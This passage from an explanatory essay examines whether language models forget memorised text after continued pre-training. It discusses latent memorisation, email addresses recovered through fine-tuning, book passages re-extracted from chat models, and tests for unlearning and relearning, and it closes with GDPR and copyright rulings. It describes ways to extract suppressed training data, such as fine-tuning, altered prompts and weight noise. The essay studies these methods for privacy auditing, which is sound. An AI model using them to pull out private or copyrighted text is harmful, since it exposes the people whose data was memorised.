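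Reciting memorised text therefore depends on general language skill more than the reverse. A model can lose passages without losing any skill, but a model that lost its English would probably lose many passages too. It would keep those it had learned so thoroughly that predicting each next word hardly depended on knowing English. So a clumsy model that still recites a licence is possible but unusual, and no published experiment on continued pre-training appears to have looked for one.

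## Can forgotten text be recovered?

Text that a model has stopped producing sometimes comes back after a small random change to the weights, or after training on data that doesn't include it. Researchers call such text latent memorisation because it can still be recovered from the weights, although ordinary prompts no longer bring it out. Barmina and colleagues tested DFM Decoder only by prompting, so some of the English passages it stopped reproducing may still be in its weights.

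### Why a failed prompt proves little

A model can have clearly memorised a passage that it is too unlikely to ever generate in practice, as Llama 3.1 70B had with much of *The Da Vinci Code*. Cooper and colleagues used unseen books to set the probability cut-offs for counting a 50-token ending as memorised. These ranged from $10^{-21}$ for *The Da Vinci Code* down to $10^{-27}$.

Suppose the cut-off for a book is $10^{-27}$ and the model gives one ending a probability of $10^{-20}$. This probability is ten million times the cut-off, which is strong evidence that the model memorised the passage. But somebody generating a million continuations a second would wait about three million years, on average, to see that ending.

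A passage below the cut-off may also be memorised. The cut-off limits how often researchers wrongly claim memorisation, but not how often they miss it.

### Three explanations for a return

Suppose DFM Decoder no longer reproduces the private letter, but starts doing so again after its developers train it on new English web pages. This could have happened for three reasons, and each needs its own control.

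| Explanation | Control | Result that rules the explanation out |
|---|---|---|
| The weights held the letter all along | Give the same new training to a twin that never saw the letter | The twin recites it too |
| The new pages contained the letter or something close to it | Remove all overlapping text from the new pages and repeat the training | The letter still returns |
| The model became better at guessing | Test similar letters that the model never trained on | The model can't complete them |

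More than one explanation can also be true at once. The weights may retain some information about the letter, but too little for the model to reproduce it until training on a similar text strengthens that information.

### Passages that vanish and return

In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) tracked passages that appeared early in a model's training and, as far as they could tell, never again. They studied two models, a Pythia model with one billion weights and Amber, with seven billion. They left out any passage that a compression program could shrink by a fifth or more, because repetitive text is easy to continue.

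They gave each model 32 tokens of a passage, had it write the next 64 by greedy decoding, and counted the edits (insertions, deletions and substitutions) needed to turn the output into the true text. They did this at 12 checkpoints of Pythia, from step 10,000 to step 43,000, and at 26 checkpoints of Amber. Neither the average number of edits nor the spread between passages showed a trend. From one checkpoint to the next, outputs moved closer to the true text about as often as they moved away from it.

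Duan and colleagues conclude that the memorisation status of a passage is largely stationary after the model first trains on it. If each stretch of training changed each passage's memorisation score by an independent random amount, the variance between passages would grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. They rejected this hypothesis for both models, with a p-value below $10^{-8}$.

This is weaker evidence of lasting memory than it sounds. The models had never memorised the vast majority of the passages, so the average would barely change even if they forgot the few they had memorised. The number of edits also can't exceed 64, which limits how much the scores can vary.

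The Hubble experiments seem to contradict the result. Pythia trained on about 70 billion tokens between steps 10,000 and 43,000, and Wei and colleagues' first-quarter model, which is the same size, forgot its planted passages over a similar stretch of training. Both findings could be right if most memorised text fades but a small minority lasts. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* found that other training text had, on average, almost no effect on the rare sequences that Pythia still recited at the end, which may explain why such a minority would last.

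Duan and colleagues found some passages that needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000, meaning the model got almost nothing right, but fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps. They regard these as latent memories but don't report what share of once-seen text behaves this way.

It is also doubtful that the models saw all these passages only once. *Uncovering Latent Memories* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the same study, searched for repeats of 512,000 passages and counted any shared run of at least 30 tokens as a repeat. Yet one of its examples of text seen once is a scientific article's Creative Commons licence notice, and the same notice appears in a great many other articles. Another is an automatic chat message that directs Spanish speakers to a different channel. At later checkpoints, the model produced a differently worded version of that message, which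 it had presumably learned from other chat logs. The published study leaves out the licence notice but keeps the chat message. Similar text elsewhere in the training data could therefore explain why some of the passages returned.

### What random changes to the weights bring out

Duan and colleagues also tried to recover the latent passages at step 10,000, before the passages had reappeared. They made 200 copies of the model, made small random changes to each copy's weights, and kept the output closest to the true text. The changes were similar in size to those ordinary training makes.

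For the latent passages, the best outputs were about as close to the true text as those from the model at step 19,000. The same method failed on passages the model had trained on but never reproduced, and on passages it had not yet trained on.

Random noise contains no text, so training data from after step 10,000 can't explain these recoveries. The information the altered copies used to produce the passages must already have been in the weights. Duan and colleagues suggest that further training, much like random noise, disrupts the model's ability to produce a memorised passage without erasing the passage.

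The overall movement of the weights is consistent with this. After 9,000 steps, the weights were 2.7 times as far from their starting point as after 1,000. Steady movement in one direction would have taken them nine times as far, and a purely random walk would have taken them three times as far. But this distance combines all the weights, so it doesn't show what happened to any particular passage.

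Guessing is harder to rule out. The latent passages had much lower loss than the passages in both comparison groups, so they may have been easier to predict, as a standard notice with a new name in it would be. A fairer comparison would use unseen passages with equally low loss, or an otherwise identical model trained without the latent passages.

Duan and colleagues made 200 attempts at each of four randomness settings, but repeated sampling didn't reliably recover the latent passages. This is unsurprising for long passages. A model that gives each of 64 tokens a probability of 0.85 reproduces the whole passage in only about three attempts per 100,000, so 200 attempts will almost certainly fail. Yet its loss on the passage is only 0.16 per token, compared with 2 or more on typical unfamiliar text. Duan and colleagues therefore recommend checking the loss to find latent memories.

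### Email addresses that appear late

Training a model on one person's data can make it output another person's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) on Wikipedia text in which they had inserted email addresses from the published correspondence of the energy company Enron, each only once. After every tenth of the training, they gave the model 25,000 prompts taken from web pages and checked its output for these addresses.

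The model didn't produce some addresses at the checkpoint just after it had trained on them, but did produce them later. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorisation. Late in training, it was about three times as common as the model producing an address at the first checkpoint after training on it. The model also started producing some addresses again after it had stopped. The researchers saw similar trends in other models and on legal text.

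To test whether these late appearances were inevitable, they took four addresses and repeated the training from when the model first saw each address to when it first produced it, seven times per address with different data each time. The address appeared in 10 of the 28 runs (35.7%). Several different sets of data could bring out an address, but most did not.

They then tested whether similar text was responsible. They took 177 addresses that had appeared late, removed any text containing the names in those addresses from the latest stretch of training data, and repeated that stretch of training. Only 10 of the addresses still appeared. The model could therefore produce an address because it had trained on text that mentioned somebody else with the same first name.

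The reruns with fresh data suggest that some of the 177 would have disappeared after any change to the data. Removing the same amount of unrelated text would show how many. The fine-tuned model may also have guessed some addresses, because an address often consists of a first name, a surname and a company's domain. The researchers checked that the original models didn't already produce the addresses, but the fine-tuned model had seen many others in the same format. Counting how often it produces real Enron addresses that were left out of its training would show how much guessing matters.

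If a model usually has to train on similar text to recover what it has forgotten, training on Danish newspapers is less likely to bring back a private English letter than training on other English letters. A developer who tests the model only after the Danish training could therefore miss text that reappears after later training in English.

### Book passages hidden by chat training

Fine-tuning can also recover much longer passages. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 on some books and tested them on others, using plot summaries as prompts. The longest copied passage was more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels led models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors.

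The fine-tuning data didn't include the test books, and no model could guess 460 words in a row, so the long copies must come from earlier training. The chat versions of these models had been trained to avoid reciting this text, but they hadn't forgotten it in the way that continued pre-training might cause.

Chat training hid much of the text that Llama 3.1 405B had memorised without removing it. The developer released the model both before and after chat training, so the two versions can be compared. By Liu and colleagues' measure, the original model reproduced up to 92% of a book, and the chat version reproduced between 10.5% and 24.5%. After they fine-tuned the chat version on Murakami, it reproduced between 49.7% and 80.3%.

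The experiment proves much less memorisation than these percentages suggest. The measure counts matches of only five words and combines them over 100 outputs for each passage. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* points out that the summaries supplied names, events and distinctive words, from which a capable model could reconstruct many short matches. For 24 of the 243 book-model pairs, the score was 20% to 51% even though no output copied more than 20 consecutive words from the requested passage.

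Liu and colleagues compared each book with outputs written for unrelated books and got an average score of 11.1%. That comparison can't show how much of a book's text a model could guess from its summary. A better one would prompt the models with summaries of books published after they were trained. Liu and colleagues also found that the overlap between a summary and its passage hardly predicted the length of the longest copy. This is evidence that the long matches were recalled from training, but it doesn't validate the short ones.

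The long matches alone still show substantial recall. For models fine-tuned on a different author's work, the average score was 48.5%, but copies of more than 50 words covered only about 3% of the text. The results varied widely between books. GPT-4o's long copies covered 68.9% of *Coraline*, a children's novel by Neil Gaiman.

Liu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning recovers text because real books resemble the original training text. As evidence, they report that fine-tuning on computer-written stories brought out almost no long copies from *The Handmaid's Tale*. *Playing Whack-a-Mole* notes that this result holds only for GPT-4o. Gemini and DeepSeek still copied up to 64 and 90 words in a row, respectively, after the same fine-tuning. Changing how a chat model responds may therefore be enough to bring out some text.

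The closest parallel in DFM Decoder is the English text that was hidden by the switch to Danish and recovered with a one-word cue. The smaller loss that remained under the prefix attack needs a different explanation, and the book experiments can't show whether fine-tuning would reverse that loss.

### Four tests for absence

Researchers can look for a forgotten passage with increasingly demanding tests. In the table, a model passes if the test finds no sign of the passage.

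| Test | The model passes if | What passing shows |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy prefix | Its most likely continuation isn't the passage | One prompt doesn't bring out the passage with one decoding method |
| Repeated sampling | The passage doesn't appear in *n* attempts | The chance per attempt is probably below about 3/*n* |
| Likelihood against a twin | It gives the passage no higher probability than a twin that never saw it | Training on the passage left no detectable advantage with the prompts tested |
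| Brief retraining | It comes to recite the passage no sooner than the twin after the same new training | Training on the passage left no detectable head start |

In this invented example, a model passes two tests and fails the others. It passes the greedy test because it goes wrong at the fifth token of a 50-token ending. It passes the second because it never produces the ending in 10,000 random attempts, which puts the chance per attempt below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. But it gives the ending a probability of $10^{-12}$, while its twin gives it $10^{-40}$, so the likelihood test reveals a large trace of the passage.

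Suppose more training lowers the first model's probability to $10^{-40}$ as well. The researchers then train both models on the passage again. The first recites it after three repetitions and the twin after eight, so the first model still had a head start. Retraining on similar text instead would test whether the passage can return without anybody supplying it. (Researchers also use retraining to check whether deliberate unlearning has worked.)

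In Duan and colleagues' experiment, the passages that returned already had unusually low loss. A likelihood test would probably have flagged them without retraining. The test also needs much less compute, provided that a suitable twin exists.

When there is no twin, unseen passages can take its place, and Cooper and colleagues give a formula for the comparison. If *N* is the number of unseen passages and *b* is the number that score at least as high as the passage in question, then

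$$p = \frac{1+b}{N+1}$$

With 999 unseen passages, *p* is 0.001 if none of them scores as high as the tested passage. A small *p* is evidence that the model memorised the passage, but a large one doesn't show that the model forgot it, because any remaining trace may be too small to distinguish from normal variation between texts.

Hubble's models would suit the more demanding tests. Researchers could take the model whose passages appeared only in the first quarter of training, retrain it on them alongside a standard model of the same size and training length, and check whether it learns them faster than the standard model. If it did, the passages would have left a usable trace even though the model appeared to have forgotten them completely.

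The Danish comparison used one of the weaker tests, with only ten random attempts per prompt. If all ten fail to reproduce a passage, the model could still have up to a 26% chance of reproducing it on each attempt, at 95% confidence. The weights of both Comma and DFM Decoder are public, so researchers could calculate each passage's probability directly. This would show whether the passages that stopped appearing had become only slightly less likely or as unlikely as text the model had never seen.

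## Can continued pre-training count as unlearning?

Continued pre-training doesn't meet the strict definition of unlearning, even when it makes a text much harder to extract. But a developer who has to delete the private letter may not need to meet that definition. Whether the Danish run, or a longer one like it, would be enough depends on what the developer wants to claim afterwards.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

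The strict definition compares two ways of arriving at a model. In one, the developer starts from the finished model and applies a removal procedure. In the other, the developer deletes the letter from the corpus and trains a new model from scratch. Training involves chance, because the starting weights and the order of the documents are random, so two runs on the same data normally end with different weights. The definition therefore compares probabilities. Let *A(D)* be the model that comes from training on a corpus *D*, *S* the data to remove, and *U* the removal procedure. *U* achieves exact unlearning if, for every set *M* of possible models,

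$$P\big[\,U(A(D),S)\in M\,\big] = P\big[\,A(D\setminus S)\in M\,\big]$$

where *D* ∖ *S* is the corpus without *S*. Somebody who examines the resulting model then learns nothing about whether *S* was in the corpus, however clever the attack.

Retraining from scratch satisfies the definition but takes a lot of computation for a large model. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, describe a method that takes less, proposed by Bourtoule and colleagues, who split the data into parts, train a model on each and combine the models. To remove a document, developers retrain only the models that were trained on it. This saves less retraining when text is repeated. If a letter appeared on twenty web pages scattered at random across a hundred parts, developers would have to retrain about 18 of the hundred models.

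Approximate unlearning aims for a model that behaves roughly like the retrained one. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) note in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that unlearning methods for language models are typically approximate because the models and their corpora are so large. Researchers then need tests to define "roughly", and a model that passes one test may fail another. For DFM Decoder, the right comparison would be a model that went through both Comma's training and the Danish run, with only the letter missing from the training data.

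Continued pre-training doesn't target any particular document. The developers of DFM Decoder would have made the same 76,000 updates whichever document somebody wanted to remove, which makes exact unlearning implausible. If such a run exactly removed any old document that it didn't replay, whatever else the corpus contained, the same reasoning could be repeated for each such document until none of the unreplayed text had any influence. DFM Decoder would then be no better at English than a new model trained only on the 30 billion tokens of the Danish run, at a very low learning rate. But it scores almost as well as Comma on English tests, so it must retain much of what Comma learned.

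This argument doesn't rule out approximate unlearning, because each document's trace could be too small to detect even though the model learned English from all the documents together. But later training doesn't guarantee this for any particular document, and researchers can check only with the attacks they know. Jagielski and colleagues define forgetting in terms of such attacks, and they stress that their definition shouldn't replace formal guarantees such as differential privacy, which limits in advance how much any one example can affect the trained model.

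### Is further training enough?

The case for treating further training as unlearning has three steps:

1. After further training, the model no longer reproduces the text.
2. The text is therefore gone from the weights.
3. The text therefore no longer influences the model.

The Danish run mostly fails at the first step, forgetting the text, because DFM Decoder kept about nine-tenths of Comma's recall. Hubble's first-quarter model passes this step because it forgot its planted passages. Average recall doesn't show whether a model has forgotten a particular letter, so the developer has to test for that letter directly.

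The developer also has to test the original model. For *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) resumed the training of Pythia checkpoints on the original data, with new passages inserted, and trained control models without them. After seeing a passage once, in a batch of 128 sequences, a model with 6.9 billion weights could recite at most 12 tokens of it on average. If the letter appeared only once in the corpus, Comma probably couldn't recite it either, so DFM Decoder's failure to do so would not be evidence of forgetting.

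Unlearning researchers have used further training as a baseline. Graves and colleagues removed images from two small datasets, 70,000 handwritten digits and 60,000 pictures of objects and living things, and continued training classifiers on the rest. After ten more passes, the picture classifier still labelled about 40% of the removed pictures correctly. They removed every 3 from the digit dataset, but after ten passes an attack that reconstructs what a class looks like still produced somewhat recognisable 3s. They conclude that further training is too slow to be practical and doesn't prevent leaks.

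Their results for individual pictures are more favourable. A membership inference attack identified 97% of the removed pictures as training data at first, 9% after one further pass, 6% after two and none after three. The 40% accuracy and the recognisable 3s measure what the classifier has learned about a kind of picture, so they bear more on catastrophic forgetting than on example-level forgetting. However, a score of zero shows only that this attack failed, and attacks have since improved.

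Two purpose-built methods were faster. One gives the removed pictures random wrong labels and trains on them briefly, and it brought the attack's success to zero within one pass. The other stores the weight change from every batch during training and later subtracts the changes from the batches that contained the removed data:

$$\theta' = \theta - \sum_{b\,\in\,B_S} \Delta_b$$

where *θ* is the finished set of weights, $B_S$ the batches that contained any of *S*, and $\Delta_b$ the change from batch *b*. The attack caught nothing immediately afterwards. But as Graves and colleagues point out, even this isn't exact, because every later update started from weights that the removed data had already changed. It would also be unwieldy for a model like Comma. Storing all 239,000 updates at two bytes per weight would take more than three petabytes.

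Jagielski and colleagues reply that forgetting is slow only for small datasets. In their experiments on larger ones, models forgot quickly enough for it to matter for privacy. This answers the complaint about speed for at least some models, but Graves and colleagues also object that further training doesn't guarantee how long forgetting will take. The Danish comparison supports that objection, because Comma's corpus is very large and DFM Decoder still kept most of its recall.

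*ParaPO* allows a small comparison between ordinary training and purpose-built methods in Llama 3.1 8B. One baseline was ordinary next-token training on paraphrases of 16,000 web passages the model had memorised. Two others, gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO), tried to unlearn a collection of book passages. Gradient ascent reverses normal training to raise the loss on the chosen text. NPO also makes the text less likely, but measures the change against a reference model. The ParaPO method trains the model to prefer a paraphrase to the memorised original.

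| Training added | Web copying | Book copying | Copying in creative writing | Quotations on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Paraphrases, next-token training | 31.9 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| Gradient ascent on the books | 28.2 | 0.4 | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| NPO on the books | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
| ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

The web, book and quotation scores are the percentage of cases in which the output overlapped the original by more than half. The creative-writing score is the share of 11-word sequences that occur in the Pile. Unlearning nearly eliminated copying from the books but changed the other copying scores little, while further training on paraphrases reduced book copying by only a quarter. The comparison favoured unlearning, because the unlearning methods trained on the same book collection that the test used, while the paraphrases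 came from web pages. Continued pre-training has the same disadvantage as the paraphrases, since developers don't choose the new corpus to counteract particular old passages. The paraphrase run also used only roughly 1.5 million tokens.

Some untargeted training reduces copying much more. Tulu 3, a chat model built from the same Llama model, had a book score of only 1.2. That score alone is not enough to show that chat training causes nearly complete unlearning, because experiments have recovered book passages from chat models by fine-tuning them on other books.

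### Suppressing text without removing it

ParaPO shows how a model can stop reciting text that it still holds. In one version, the researchers added an instruction to each training example, so that the model learned to prefer the paraphrase with "Copying: No" and the original with "Copying: Yes". They trained Tulu 3 on these examples and general chat data. With "Copying: No", the resulting model had a web score of 7.6 and a quotation score of 10.5. With "Copying: Yes", it scored 16.1 and 27.5, close to Tulu's original 19.9 and 28.0. The weights were identical in both tests, so the low scores came from suppression, which a developer who tested only with "Copying: No" would have missed.

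Huang and colleagues found a similar problem with methods meant to remove text. They tested these methods on GPT-Neo 125M, a small model that could recite the 50 tokens following certain 50-token prompts, rather than on the Pythia models with inserted passages. The three methods were gradient ascent, fine-tuning only some of the weights, and removing individual neurons (small processing units in the network). They tested each passage with about 1,000 altered prompts. Some prompts were shorter, some continued up to 20 tokens into the passage, and others replaced a word with a similar one.

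After gradient ascent, the longest match averaged 19 tokens with the original prompt and 35 with the best prompt that started or ended elsewhere. For gradient ascent and partial fine-tuning, the share of passages the model could reproduce in full rose from 22% to 56%. Removing neurons worked better, with average matches of 4 and 14 tokens, but the model often got stuck repeating itself when the prompts changed. Earlier studies had found that all three methods also make models worse at predicting other text.

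The average match length increased partly because the test compares the result from one prompt with the best result from about a thousand prompts, some of which revealed part of the answer. A control model that had never seen the passages would show how much this contributed. But guessing is unlikely to explain many complete 50-token matches. Testing DFM Decoder with the same altered prompts would be useful, because Barmina and colleagues used only one opening per document.

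Comparing the twin models suggests why removal damages other abilities. In an experiment on models with 160 million weights, the control correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in the passages its twin had memorised. For the rest, the researchers copied internal signals from the twin into the control while both processed the same prompt, which could make the control produce the next memorised token. In most layers, more than half of the successful cases still worked when the control used its own weights to process the copied signals. The control had learned those weights from ordinary text, so reciting the passage depended partly on general language skill. The effect nearly vanished for sequences of four tokens, which suggests that no single part of the network held the whole passage.

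Altered prompts would also be a good test of the Pythia model that stopped reproducing 64 sequences after researchers removed a tiny share of its weights, since the model may still store the text.

### When forgotten text is relearned

Even tests with altered prompts can miss memorised text that later training brings back. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model to memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, then used gradient ascent and other methods to unlearn it. They then trained the unlearned models on generated facts about the main characters, which included none of the excerpt's text. When the models were given the first halves of fifteen 80-word passages, their continuations were closer to the original than they had been after unlearning, and some were verbatim.

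If unlearning damaged the model's English, the average score overstates how much memorised text the model recovered. The score measures word overlap, so a model that went from gibberish to fluent sentences about Harry Potter would score higher without having recovered the excerpt. The verbatim continuations are better evidence, but 15 passages are too few to estimate how often they occur.

A simpler experiment by the same researchers gives clearer evidence. They trained a model on long lists of first names in which "Anthony" was sometimes followed by "Mark", then unlearned lists containing the pair until the model no longer produced it. They then retrained the model on parts of those lists that stopped at "Anthony". When the original training data had contained the pair seven times, the model produced it in 100% of tests after 17 steps of retraining. With five occurrences the rate was 97%,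 with three it was 23%, and with one the pair never returned. The failure to return after one occurrence makes it unlikely that the model was just guessing a common name.

The content of the retraining text also mattered. The success rate was 100% for English text ending in "Anthony", 20% for lists of women's names, and 9% for both gibberish and Japanese text ending in "Anthony". This fits the expectation that Danish would be less likely than English to bring back an English letter, although a list of names is a very artificial test.

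*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that the topic of the new text plays only a limited part in bringing content back, and that shared sentence structure matters more. A developer who checks whether the letter returns should therefore retrain on unrelated letters that follow the same conventions, as well as on texts about the same person. The researchers also found that breaking up the rigid structure of the text to be forgotten made unlearning faster and relearning harder.

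A perfectly unlearned model wouldn't recover the removed content from data that doesn't contain it, so relearning from such data is strong evidence that unlearning was incomplete. But these experiments don't show that text lost during continued pre-training would return as easily. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of a few chosen texts, often in a short run, whereas training on tens of billions of tokens of new text may overwrite the old information more thoroughly. Hu and colleagues found that recovery was harder after longer unlearning.

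### Influence without the wording

Even if no test can recover the letter's wording, the model might still give the writer's address when asked. It might also have learned the address from a newspaper that quoted the letter, in which case erasing the letter alone would not remove the address. The model might also keep a faint trace of the training order, like the one Alice looked for in Bob's model.

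These traces differ greatly in importance. Most people who want a letter deleted care about the address in it, and few would care about a correlation that takes a million texts to detect. Exact unlearning fails if either remains. A developer making a more practical claim has to say which kinds of influence the person wants removed and test for each one.

### What can users actually extract?

A developer could reply that this asks too much, since the danger to the letter's writer comes from what people can get out of the model. Suppose a company offers its model only as a chat service, and a user who supplies the letter's first lines has a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting the rest. If users supplied those lines ten billion times, the chance of the letter ever appearing would be about 1%. Any trace of the letter left in the weights would then matter very little in practice.

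This is a good argument for a claim about risk, provided the developer says who can use the model and how. Altered prompts may be much more likely than the original to produce the text. Hu and colleagues point out that outsiders can fine-tune a model, either from public weights or through a commercial service, and might bring the text back that way. For DFM Decoder, Comma's weights are still public, so anyone who wanted the letter could use the older model. Further training protects people only if the developer also withdraws the original model, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

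### Legal positions on memorised data

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent application of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), says in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the model wasn't designed to reveal it. According to the EDPB, authorities should decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model must carry only an insignificant likelihood that personal data could be extracted from it or obtained through queries, for every person whose data went into training.

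The assessment covers all the means the developer or somebody else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and available technology. It must also consider direct access to the model, so testing a chat window alone isn't enough. The EDPB considers that if a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, and can show that its later operation involves no personal data, the GDPR wouldn't apply to that operation. A developer could use continued pre-training as part of the evidence that a model is anonymous, but a 10% fall in average recall would be very weak support, because the standard protects each individual.

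Copyright courts have asked whether the model contains a copy. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court treated both the memorisation of the lyrics of nine songs in the model and their appearance in outputs as reproduction. Simple prompts, such as a request for a song's chorus, produced text close enough to the originals to convince the court that the model had memorised them. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in both the model and its answers. *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court.

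The Munich court took the same view of Suno, a music generator, on 31 July 2026. According to CMS's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), it found that storing protected songs in the model infringes the reproduction right, though that judgment isn't final either. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case* reports that the order requires Suno to stop storing six works as parameters inside the model. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* explains that a UK court, however, rejected the claim that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy, because its weights don't store the protected works.

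In the OpenAI case, outputs served as evidence that the model contained the lyrics. If further training stopped the lyrics from appearing, that evidence would be missing for the new model. But a court might not accept their absence from a few outputs as proof that the weights no longer contain them.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

In the table, a "twin" is a model that had the same original training and continued pre-training but never saw the text in question.

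| Claim after continued pre-training | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This prompt no longer produces the text | The original model produced it with the same prompt and settings, and the new one doesn't |
| The model reproduces less of its original corpus | The same large sample of prompts for both models, with an interval for the difference |
| The new data caused the reduction | A control model trained for equally long on the original mixture |
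| Users are very unlikely to see the text | The probability of the text under realistic and altered prompts, the expected number of attempts, and the kinds of access users have |
| The wording has left no detectable trace in the weights | Probabilities no higher than the twin's, and no head start over the twin when both train on related text or on the text itself |
| The model no longer knows what the text said | Answers to reworded questions that are no better than the twin's |
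| The model is anonymous in the EDPB's sense | Documentation that extraction is insignificantly likely for every person in the training data, including by direct access to the model |
| The run achieved approximate unlearning | Behaviour close to the twin's on a stated set of tests, including strong attacks and relearning |
| The run achieved exact unlearning | A proof that the procedure produces the same distribution of models as retraining without the text, which no set of tests can replace |
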